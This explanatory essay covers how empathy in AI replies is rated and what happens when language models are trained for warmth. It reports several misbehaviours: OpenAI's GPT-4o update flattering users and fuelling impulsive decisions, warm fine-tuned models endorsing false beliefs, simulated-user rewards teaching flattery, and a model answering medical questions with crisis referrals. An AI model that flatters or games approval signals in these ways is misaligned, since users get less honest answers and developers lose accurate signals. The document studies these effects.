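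The study shows that a model can apply a standard consistently once someone has explained it and given a few examples, which is useful because experts are slow and expensive. The university's announcement, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes models as judging the nuances of empathy almost as well as human experts, a fair summary only for people who accept these experts' standard.

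Gemini agreed least with the experts on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its kappa with the experts was 0.17, compared with 0.49 between the experts. In another test of all three models with two styles of prompt, kappa ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. A company that used such a model to check a support chatbot could therefore miss some of the chatbot's most hurtful replies.

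### Where the experts agreed

The table gives weighted kappas for ten of the 21 questions. The experts' figure is the median of their three pairs.

| Question | Between experts | Crowd with experts | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Turning to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
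| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Would feel validated (Perceived Empathy) | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Would feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

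The experts agreed most about questions, suggestions and stories about oneself, which readers can find in the text. They agreed least about whether a reply communicated understanding. On "Interpretations", two experts agreed well, at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29, apparently because that expert understood the question differently. Kumar and colleagues attribute such results to unclear definitions. The median of three scores tends to be close to the two that agree, which helps explain how Gemini could reach 0.59 agreement with the panel when the experts' agreement with one another was half that.

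Fluency is an exception among the visible qualities. The experts' agreement on it was only 0.28, perhaps because nearly every reply was easy to read, which left little room for agreement beyond chance.

The experts agreed fairly well on the questions about feeling understood or validated, which is puzzling because raters cannot see those feelings. In fact, Perceived Empathy had the highest average agreement of the four scales, at 0.60, compared with 0.55 for Lend an Ear, 0.46 for EPITOME and 0.41 for Empathetic Dialogues. Length may be part of the reason, because the Perceived Empathy conversations had about three times as many words as EPITOME's and so gave raters more evidence.

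A better explanation is that the questions overlap. Kumar and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor for each question, which measures how well answers to the scale's other questions predict the answer to that one. A factor above 10 means the other answers account for more than 90% of the variation. All three Empathetic Dialogues questions exceeded 10, as did eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. An expert who expected a reply to make someone feel understood nearly always expected it to make them feel validated, accepted and seen too.

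The experts had probably formed one overall impression of each reply and recorded it several times. They shared that impression, so their kappas were respectable. But nine such scores contain little more information than one or two, so their total is a less thorough measure than it appears. If the overall impression came mostly from a gentle tone, for example, the total would count tone several times, and training a model to raise it would mainly reward tone.

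### Are the experts right?

The experts' agreement shows that they score consistently, but not that their scores measure empathy, since they may agree only because they learned the same rules. The prompt for the models includes many of these rules, such as that a supporter should acknowledge feelings before trying to solve anything, ask open questions, and get permission before giving advice. It also includes an example of trying to fix the problem too soon, in which a supporter suggests a therapist to someone who is overwhelmed.

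These rules are sensible for a volunteer listener. But some people who write to an assistant want the name of a therapist and find it tiresome to get sympathy first.

The case for trusting the experts is good when the question is about visible behaviour. Whether a reply explores someone's feelings has something close to a right answer, and on that question the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.51, compared with 0.76 between the experts. The four readings of "we all wish things were different" can hardly all be correct either. The experts also had not trained together for this study. Communication researchers normally train coders together until they agree well enough, so Kumar and colleagues regard their experts' figures as a lower bound.

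This defence doesn't work for questions about how the recipient would feel, because recipients can answer those themselves. The Perceived Empathy data include recipients' own answers to six of the nine questions. On those six, the experts' agreement with one another was between 0.55 and 0.65, but their median kappa with the recipients was 0.11. The untrained crowd, which looked worse by the experts' standard, agreed more closely with the recipients, at 0.33.

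Kumar and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Most recipients gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, possibly out of politeness, and the crowd was generous too, so the two groups may agree mainly because both score high. Weighted kappa cannot rule this out, since it counts a constant gap as disagreement. Suppose the experts gave every reply two points less than its recipient did, and each set of scores had a standard deviation of one point. The experts would rank the replies in the same order as the recipients did, but weighted kappa would be only 2 / (1 + 1 + 2²), or about 0.33. The experts' kappa of 0.11 therefore shows that their scores are a poor substitute for recipients' scores, but not how well they can tell a better reply from a worse one. A correlation would measure that better.

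Recipients also respond to who they think wrote a reply. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that readers who don't know who wrote a reply often judge a language model's replies more empathic than people's. But recipients feel less heard and validated by a reply labeled as AI than by a comparable one that appears to come from a person. A rater who sees only the text therefore cannot give a score that is right both with and without the label.

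### Lay readers in place of patients

Some researchers prefer lay raters for this reason. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) wanted to determine, before anyone writes an answer, whether a patient's online message to a doctor calls for empathy. A question about the right dose of a drug, for example, may need only the dose. The researchers chose raters without medical training, reasoning that patients will judge the doctor's answer, and they cite research in which doctors' ratings of their own empathy did not match their patients' ratings.

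The two raters were both from Pakistan, a man with a degree in computer science and a woman with a degree in linguistics. After practising together on 200 messages, they independently labelled another 1,296. They agreed 76% of the time on whether the doctor should express warmth or concern (kappa = 0.52), and 69% of the time on whether the doctor should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances (kappa = 0.40). The second result is almost the same as in the example of the two raters who agree on 70 replies out of 100. Again the raters found understanding harder to judge than warmth.

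But neither rater had written the messages. Lay readers may lack medical training, as the patient does, but they don't share her illness or fears, so this design captures the recipient's point of view only indirectly. When one patient asked about pain and her menstrual cycle, the female rater saw distress and the male rater saw a request for a diagnosis, a disagreement the patient could have settled.

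Lay raters also miss things that a doctor would notice, including some patients' reasons to be frightened. GPT-4o labelled the same messages and marked 100 as calling for an emotional response because of serious symptoms, although both raters had disagreed. One of the researchers reread 25 of these. He judged the model right in 10, including one about complications after a liver transplant, and thought its label exaggerated the seriousness of 11, including one about a numb lip after dental work. The other four were debatable.

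Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, replaced people's scores of their own empathy with a language model's wherever the two were far enough apart. They treated those self-scores as errors. The people had written essays after reading news stories about harm to others, and had scored their own feelings from 1 to 7 on six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness. One wrote that her heart was breaking for the children in a war but gave herself a 1, while two language models gave her essay 6.4 and 6.08. Another summarised a mining disaster flatly and gave himself a 7, while the models gave him less than 2.

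The results partly support replacing writers' self-scores with a language model's, even though a person can be moved and write a dull essay, or feel little and know which phrases to use. Hasan and colleagues trained a small model on the corrected scores and tested how well it predicted other writers' original self-scores. In one comparison, replacing only the self-scores that differed from the language model's by more than four points raised the median correlation from 0.54 to 0.59, which suggests that some of the replaced scores were careless. Replacing nearly all the self-scores lowered the correlation to 0.48, so the writers evidently knew something about their own feelings that the language model could not recover from their essays.

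Different raters suit different judgments. A trained reader, or a model with good instructions, can count the questions in a reply and identify advice. Only the recipient can report whether she felt understood. Researchers can check her answer for carelessness without assuming that an outside rater knows better. Judging whether a frightening symptom deserved more concern depends partly on medical knowledge.

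### The same questionnaire in different countries

GPT-4o also often labelled emotional distress or hardship where the two Pakistani raters found none. Randhawa and colleagues reviewed 45 of these disagreements and concluded that the model had mistaken physical discomfort for distress in 75–80% of them. They suspect that its labels reflect Western norms in its training data. They may be right, but two raters cannot represent Pakistan, and the model may label distress too readily in people of any culture. It could also list several reasons for each label, whereas the raters mostly gave one.

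Psychologists have a more formal way to find out whether a scale works the same way in two countries, which they call testing for measurement invariance. They model each answer on a questionnaire as

answer = starting point + slope × empathy + error

A question's starting point is the answer expected from someone at zero on the empathy scale, and its slope is how much the answer rises with empathy. The test has three stages. Configural invariance means the same questions belong together in both countries. Metric invariance means each question also has the same slope in both countries. Scalar invariance means the starting points match too, and researchers can safely compare average scores only if it holds.

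One item on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common empathy questionnaire, is "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person". Suppose that people in two countries are equally soft-hearted, but in one of them claiming this about oneself is immodest. Answers there might be half a point lower, which would make people in that country look less empathic on this item than they are.

*How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?* reports such a test of this questionnaire on Chinese and Indonesian participants. The researchers found configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance, and advised caution in comparing average scores. Even the first two results look doubtful, because the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for the configural model and 0.66 for the metric one. *Perceived Parental Support and Adolescents’ Positive Self-Beliefs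 and Levels of Distress*, a study of four countries, treats values above 0.90 as reasonable. By that standard, the questionnaire's basic structure did not fit these two groups well, so the scores may not have had the same meaning even within one country.

The index has separate sections for taking another person's perspective, feeling concern, identifying with fictional characters and becoming distressed oneself. *Factorial validity and measurement invariance across gender groups of the German version* (2020) calls the index the most widely used measure of empathy, but reports that many of the German questions were related to more than one section. *Culture–Sex Interaction and the Self-Report Empathy in Australians and Mainland Chinese* notes that some researchers do not regard the sections on fiction and personal distress as measures of empathy. Another questionnaire, the Empathy Quotient,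 was designed to give a single total. Two studies that report "empathy scores" can therefore be measuring rather different things.

Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. In *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain*, British participants reported more concern than East Asian participants for people in the same videos. Their averages were 1.85 and 1.26, a sizeable difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The British participants may have felt more concern, been more willing to report it, or understood the questions differently. Earlier comparisons of Western and Asian participants gave inconsistent results, and some used very small samples. One compared 16 students from six Western countries with 17 from mainland China.

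A large sample alone doesn't make empathy scores comparable across countries. Sara Konrath, who studies philanthropy at Indiana University, and her colleagues analysed answers from 104,365 people in 63 countries. Konrath writes that they had expected to learn whether empathy clearly differs by culture, but were left with new questions about what people in different countries mean by empathy. ZME Science reported the study as a ranking with Ecuador at the top, but such a ranking is valid only if equally empathetic people would get the same score in all 63 countries. The ZME report also quotes the researchers' complaint that studies of empathy have generally relied on North American college students.

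These questionnaires all ask people about themselves, whereas the four conversation scales rate replies, so a failure of invariance in the questionnaires does not prove a failure in the scales. But the raters of replies face a similar difficulty. All 200 conversations in the study by Kumar and colleagues were in English, and most took place between strangers. The rule against unsolicited advice may not suit every family. If the daughter told an aunt about her mother, and the aunt immediately offered to take the mother in for a month, some families would find this the most comforting reply possible. On Lend an Ear, it would earn no points for validation, questions or paraphrase, and might lose points as unsolicited advice.

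To find out whether such replies comfort people more in one country than in another, researchers would need recipients in both countries to score the same replies. They would also have to check that recipients who felt equally comforted gave the same score.

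## What happens when a model is trained to score well on empathy?

A model trained to score well on empathic communication may learn to raise its score in ways that have little to do with empathy. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, a general problem that economists call Goodhart's law.

Suppose a rater's score S for a reply is the sum of two parts, how well the reply serves the user (Q) and how pleasant it is to read (P):

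S = Q + P

If Q and P vary independently and by the same amount, a reply that scores two points above average on S will typically be one point better on each. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a set is therefore a reasonable way to find a good one. Training is riskier because it produces new kinds of reply. Suppose the model starts agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, which adds two points to P and takes one from Q. S rises by one point, so training makes such replies more common, and a developer who tracks only S sees improvement while users get worse answers.

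*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how these models talk, reports that raters often prefer replies that match a user's stated view, so training on their ratings can make a model less truthful. The review also describes an evaluation in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it, and later explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had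 looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user says she will quit her job tomorrow because she is furious with her manager. A candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The candid reply wins on the primary signal alone. If user ratings are added with weight w, the totals are 8 + 4w and 6 + 9w, so the flattering reply wins once w exceeds 0.4, even though the primary signal is still part of the score.

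Users noticed the flattery, but OpenAI also lists more serious effects: validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward.

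By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The company has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when the metrics look good. Its explanation is plausible, but several things changed at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

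### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of a warmer tone alone under controlled conditions. They started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection called ShareGPT. They filtered out unsuitable content, sorted the rest by type (factual questions, requests for advice, refusals and so on) and sampled the types equally, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. To check the rewrites, the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals.

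The researchers used the new conversations to fine-tune Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small extra set of examples. They tracked warmth with SocioT Warmth, a metric that uses an old language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

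The models learned by imitation. Unlike RLHF, this procedure does not maximise a score, so no reward encouraged them to agree with anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues still expected accuracy to fall. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting others, and a model trained on human writing may have learned these habits along with warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medical knowledge (MedQA), using 125 questions for Disinfo and 500 for each of the others. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.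 The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks, so a model that gave 10 wrong answers in 100 would now give about 17. The researchers give the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief.

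The researchers then added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, a relationship with the assistant or how much was at stake, and others stated a false belief, for example that the capital of France is London.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
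| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

False beliefs also caused errors in the original models, so the table shows only the additional errors that came with warmth training. The effect of sadness is the most worrying, because developers most want an assistant to be warm with sad users. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

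The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* repeats it. This range cannot describe the average effect on any of the four tasks, since all four averages are below 10 points. Even for the hardest messages, the combined figure for all five models is 12.1 points, so the top of the range must come from particular models on particular tasks or wordings. A better summary is 7.43 points for a plain question and 11 or 12 points when the user is sad or mistaken.

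### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether such damage could explain their results. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests as often as the originals did.

Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But errors increased by only about 0.32 points for every 100 fewer characters, so length accounts for roughly half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a 6.99-point rise in errors.

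Their most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also reduced accuracy, though less consistently.

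Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the Nature study lacked a control trained on the same kind of conversations with their tone unchanged. They built a larger version of the ShareGPT set, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on the original replies. These plain versions also deteriorated. Llama-8b's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25%, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 65%. Warm versions of the same models did no worse overall than the plain ones. On the four test sets closest to those in the Nature study, the warm versions averaged about two percentage points higher, mainly because of a small DeepSeek-R1 model.

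Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training data, which are long casual chats, and the tests, which are short questions. This is a serious objection to comparing a warm model only with its original, but less so to comparing warm and cold models, which were trained on the same conversations. The plain replies were also an imperfect control, because they came from older versions of ChatGPT, and training a newer model on an older one's answers may lower its accuracy whatever their tone.

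A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports the view they dispute. They built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, which should have removed most of the mismatch, and had GPT-4o answer them all warmly. This time, accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed little. They also measured honesty under pressure, by whether a model contradicts the answers it gives without pressure. It fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. A version whose tone varied with the subject did better in all three, and in Qwen honesty rose by 20 points. Warmth in every reply therefore still seems to have done some harm, though narrower harm than the Nature study suggests.

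They also placed emotional sentences before or after 1,664 factual questions, making 13,312 test cases. Honesty under pressure improved in all six model versions they tested, by 5 to 24 points, but medical reasoning declined in five. The original Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes responded to upset users' medical questions with a referral to crisis services, which sounded concerned but left the question unanswered.

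They also found that the warmth metric, SocioT Warmth, does worse than chance at identifying which of two replies people judged more empathetic. It picked the same reply as people only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini agreed with people 78% and 80% of the time. This does not invalidate the Nature study, in which people confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer, but it is a reason not to treat the study's results as conclusions about empathy.

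### Do newer models have the same problem?

The five models in the Nature study date from 2024, and the models that Shi and colleagues trained are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) covers 13 fairly small models that anyone can download, and compares how they behave when playing agreeable and disagreeable characters. Agreeable characters were considerably more sycophantic in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect was weaker in other models, and in some it disappeared or reversed. The relationship between warmth and sycophancy evidently varies between models.

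The more recent *FIGS* (2026) tests eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6, on 500 conversations. Of these, 390 test whether the model is sycophantic, and the other 110 test whether it withholds validation when the user deserves some. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Seven of the eight withheld due validation in at most 5.5% of cases.

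Telling the models to put accuracy first clearly reduced sycophancy in all eight. But across the 500 conversations, seven of them failed significantly more often to acknowledge feelings that deserved it, and about half of the new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of the four models tested. *FIGS* examines finished products and does not train them to be warmer, so it cannot show whether warmth training would harm a 2026 model as much as it harmed the 2024 ones. It does show that developers had not yet separated the two qualities.

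### Simulated feelings as a reward

The most direct way to train for empathy is to make someone's feelings the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent did this with simulated users. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, play people who need support, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to talk to them.

Each simulated user has a personality, a life situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. Training then goes as follows:

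1. The simulated user opens the conversation with a problem.
2. The model in training replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how this character would feel on reading the reply, writes down the character's thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It writes the character's next message in keeping with the new mood.
5. The conversation continues to a set limit, or ends early if the character is satisfied or the score falls to zero.
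6. The final score divided by 100 becomes the reward for training, as a reward model's score does in RLHF.

On 100 new scenarios, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that failed, scoring below 10, dropped from 76% to 9%. These results are for the best of several versions, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A version trained without that step reached 61.7. The best version's general abilities changed little. Its mathematics score went from 77.8 to 76.6, programming from 26.7 to 28.0, and instruction-following from 70.4 to 68.6.

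Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable", a term researchers normally use for mathematics or programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code. A simulated feeling has no correct value to compare it with. DeepSeek-V3 does output an explanation for each change in the score, so one can verify that the change follows from the character's description and the conversation so far. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, which returns only a number. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that scores from this kind of simulation correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and the main test, so some of the gain may come from learning what its simulated users like rather than what real distressed people like.

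The users' hidden wishes determine what the model learns. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes he is blameless and wants the other person to agree, and in 57 the user wants sincere praise. A model can get full marks from the first group by taking their side, regardless of what happened. But another 66 users want help reflecting on their own conduct, and 66 more want a critical analysis of what went wrong. During training, the model praised and empathized more often. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice was better received.

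Wang and colleagues also trained a model with stricter simulated users, who hid their wishes better and responded less readily to general encouragement. This model scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test. On the strict test it scored 44.7, below the 59.6 of the model trained with the easier users. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, developers have a practical reason to choose easily pleased simulated users, though these are also the most likely to teach flattery.

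*RLVER* does not test whether the trained model agrees with false beliefs or gives wrong facts. Shi and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment that trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, with their own empathy reward. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty under pressure declined, and sycophancy increased slightly. Tests of mathematics and programming do not measure these effects. The result is tentative because it comes from a single training run.

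### Readers who rate AI above people

Models already score well on the measures that training for empathy would raise. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale and chose the reply that better addressed the experience.

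In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five writers, out of ten, whom research staff had picked as the most compassionate. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and theirs 3.50. In the third, the human writers were volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, and GPT-4 averaged 4.08 to their 3.47. Participants who did not know who had written each reply chose the AI's 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw accurate labels. The AI's advantage was larger for accounts of suffering than for accounts of joy.

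These are respectable results, and the model's lack of feelings does not count against them, because empathic communication is a property of text. The comparison does favour the model in one respect, because the crisis-line volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where they can listen and ask questions, but here had to write a single short reply to a stranger. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also point out that their raters were onlookers, not the people receiving the replies.

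An AI's answers can be rated highly for compassion without being less accurate. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which healthcare professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit as more empathetic and of higher quality than doctors' answers. Ovsyannikova's team did not test accuracy in its own experiments. Participants had no facts to check, so a reply that told a writer she was right to blame her sister would not have been rated lower for being unfair to the sister.

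### Is the trade-off necessary?

An assistant can be warm without saying anything false. It can tell a man who feels down and believes the earth is flat that it is sorry he is having a hard time and that the earth is round. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of honest disagreement from people skilled at it, such as good therapists.

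Part of the damage seems to come from how developers specify warmth. The Nature study's instruction was to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, whatever the subject. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this instruction, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about personal struggles and direct about facts, it scored higher on TriviaQA than with any of the other seven instructions they tried. The effect differed in other models. The friendly instruction raised Llama-8b's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a longer, more detailed instruction helped it reason, but halved its medical reasoning score.

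Their training experiment with a varying tone followed the same idea. The examples were direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed a view on the model, professional for medicine and warm for emotional distress. All three models became less sycophantic, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off, but the improvement was small. Llama had the best result, going from resisting the user's opinion 3.7% of the time to 9.6%. Models trained to be warm everywhere also scored higher on empathy in almost every comparison. Developers can therefore reduce the conflict by limiting when a model is warm, but nobody has yet shown that they can remove it.

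Rewarding a model for the user's immediate approval inherently conflicts with rewarding it for honesty and care. People sometimes dislike a correction however kindly an assistant phrases it, and caring for someone can mean opposing what she wants now. A better description of warmth will not help in these cases, because the honest reply still scores lower. Developers would have to add a separate signal for truth and give it enough weight to offset the loss of approval.

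A separate accuracy signal is feasible for trivia or medicine, where someone can write down the right answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also found early evidence that warm models side with users too readily in personal matters, where no list of right answers exists. If the woman whose mother wants her to move home asks what paid care costs, an accuracy signal can penalise a wrong figure. If she writes that she has already decided to refuse and hopes this isn't selfish, a model trained for warmth will probably reassure her, and there is no answer key for checking whether it should have.

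## Whose judgements set the scale?

When a question has no answer key, developers use people's judgements instead. What an assistant tells a woman whose mother wants her to move home therefore depends partly on whom the developer hired to compare replies. At least in a simple case, we can use the mathematics of reward models to calculate how much.

### How votes become a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. If reply A has the score rA and reply B has the score rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is

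P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives it a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%.

The formula also works in reverse. If raters prefer A with probability P, then A's lead is

rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call the right-hand side the log odds, and Ouyang and colleagues describe score differences in InstructGPT's reward model in the same terms.

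Training pushes the scores towards this value. For each comparison, the model incurs a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the reply that the rater chose. The penalty is close to zero if the model was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong. When a share p of raters prefers A, the average penalty for the pair is

−p ln(P) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

This is smallest when P equals p. A reward model that fits its data well therefore gives A a lead that matches A's share of the votes.

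Now suppose the raters come from two groups, with invented numbers for illustration. In group 1, 90% of raters prefer reply A, which stresses the daughter's right to set limits. In group 2, 20% do, and the rest prefer reply B, which stresses her duty to her family. If 80% of the raters come from group 1, the share who prefer A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and A leads by ln(0.76 / 0.24), or about 1.15 points. If 20% come from group 1, the share is 0.34 and A trails by about 0.66 points.

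| Raters from group 1 | Share of all raters who prefer A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 43% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| 0% | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The two replies are the same in every row.

A single lead also doesn't show how the raters disagreed. A would lead by the same 1.15 points if all the raters came from one fairly united group, 76% of whom preferred it. The developer may not be able to tell these cases apart, because Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. They acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target when labellers disagree, and suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. In the example, counting each vote from group 2 four times would give the two groups equal weight in the 80% panel and cut A's lead to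 0.20, but someone at the company would have to choose that weight.

### From a lead to a habit

The last step of RLHF can turn a modest lead into a near-certainty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this step approximates. The trained assistant's probability of giving a reply is proportional to

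(starting probability of the reply) × exp(k × score)

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(k × A's lead), where k is larger when the developer allows the assistant to move further from its starting version.

Suppose the assistant was equally likely to give either reply before this step, and the reward model scores A 1.15 higher than B. If k is 1, the assistant will give A 76% of the time, the same as the raters' share. If k is 5, it will give A more than 99% of the time. The 24% of raters who preferred B will hardly ever see their view in the assistant's answers, even though the reward model recorded their votes correctly.

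The formula also contains the starting probability, which raters do not control. If pretraining had made B nine times as likely as A, then with k at 1 the assistant would give A only 26% of the time, despite the raters' clear preference for it. With k at 5, it would give A 97% of the time. These values of k are illustrative, and real training only approximates the formula, but the raters' influence on the outcome is clearly a matter of degree, and developers control how strong it is.

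### Who the raters were

In 2022, when the method was new, developers published most of what outsiders know about their raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them partly because their answers on a test agreed with its researchers' answers. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also favours people who share the researchers' views.

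OpenAI hired a second group of labellers through the same two companies but without the screening test, and kept their judgements out of the training data. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did (77.3% against 72.6%) and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly. So the model had not simply learned the quirks of the 40 screened labellers. But the new labellers came from the same labour market, so OpenAI could not learn from them how, say, retired people in rural Kenya would have ranked the replies.

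Anthropic's early raters came from a narrower geographic range. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues first recruited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added people from Upwork. They also tried an international pool, but its work looked considerably worse in spot checks. They had not studied the difference systematically, so they could not say whether the international workers were careless or wrote in a style the researchers liked less.

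Roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when Anthropic reviewed its workforce. If that share held for the first 86,000 comparisons, these workers made an average of more than 3,000 each. Anthropic then decided which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges of replies.

The company largely let these workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of intuitions would be more useful than a smaller, carefully checked dataset. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's because it measures agreement between researchers and workers rather than among workers. Even so, a reward model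 fitted to the researchers' choices would have scored many replies differently.

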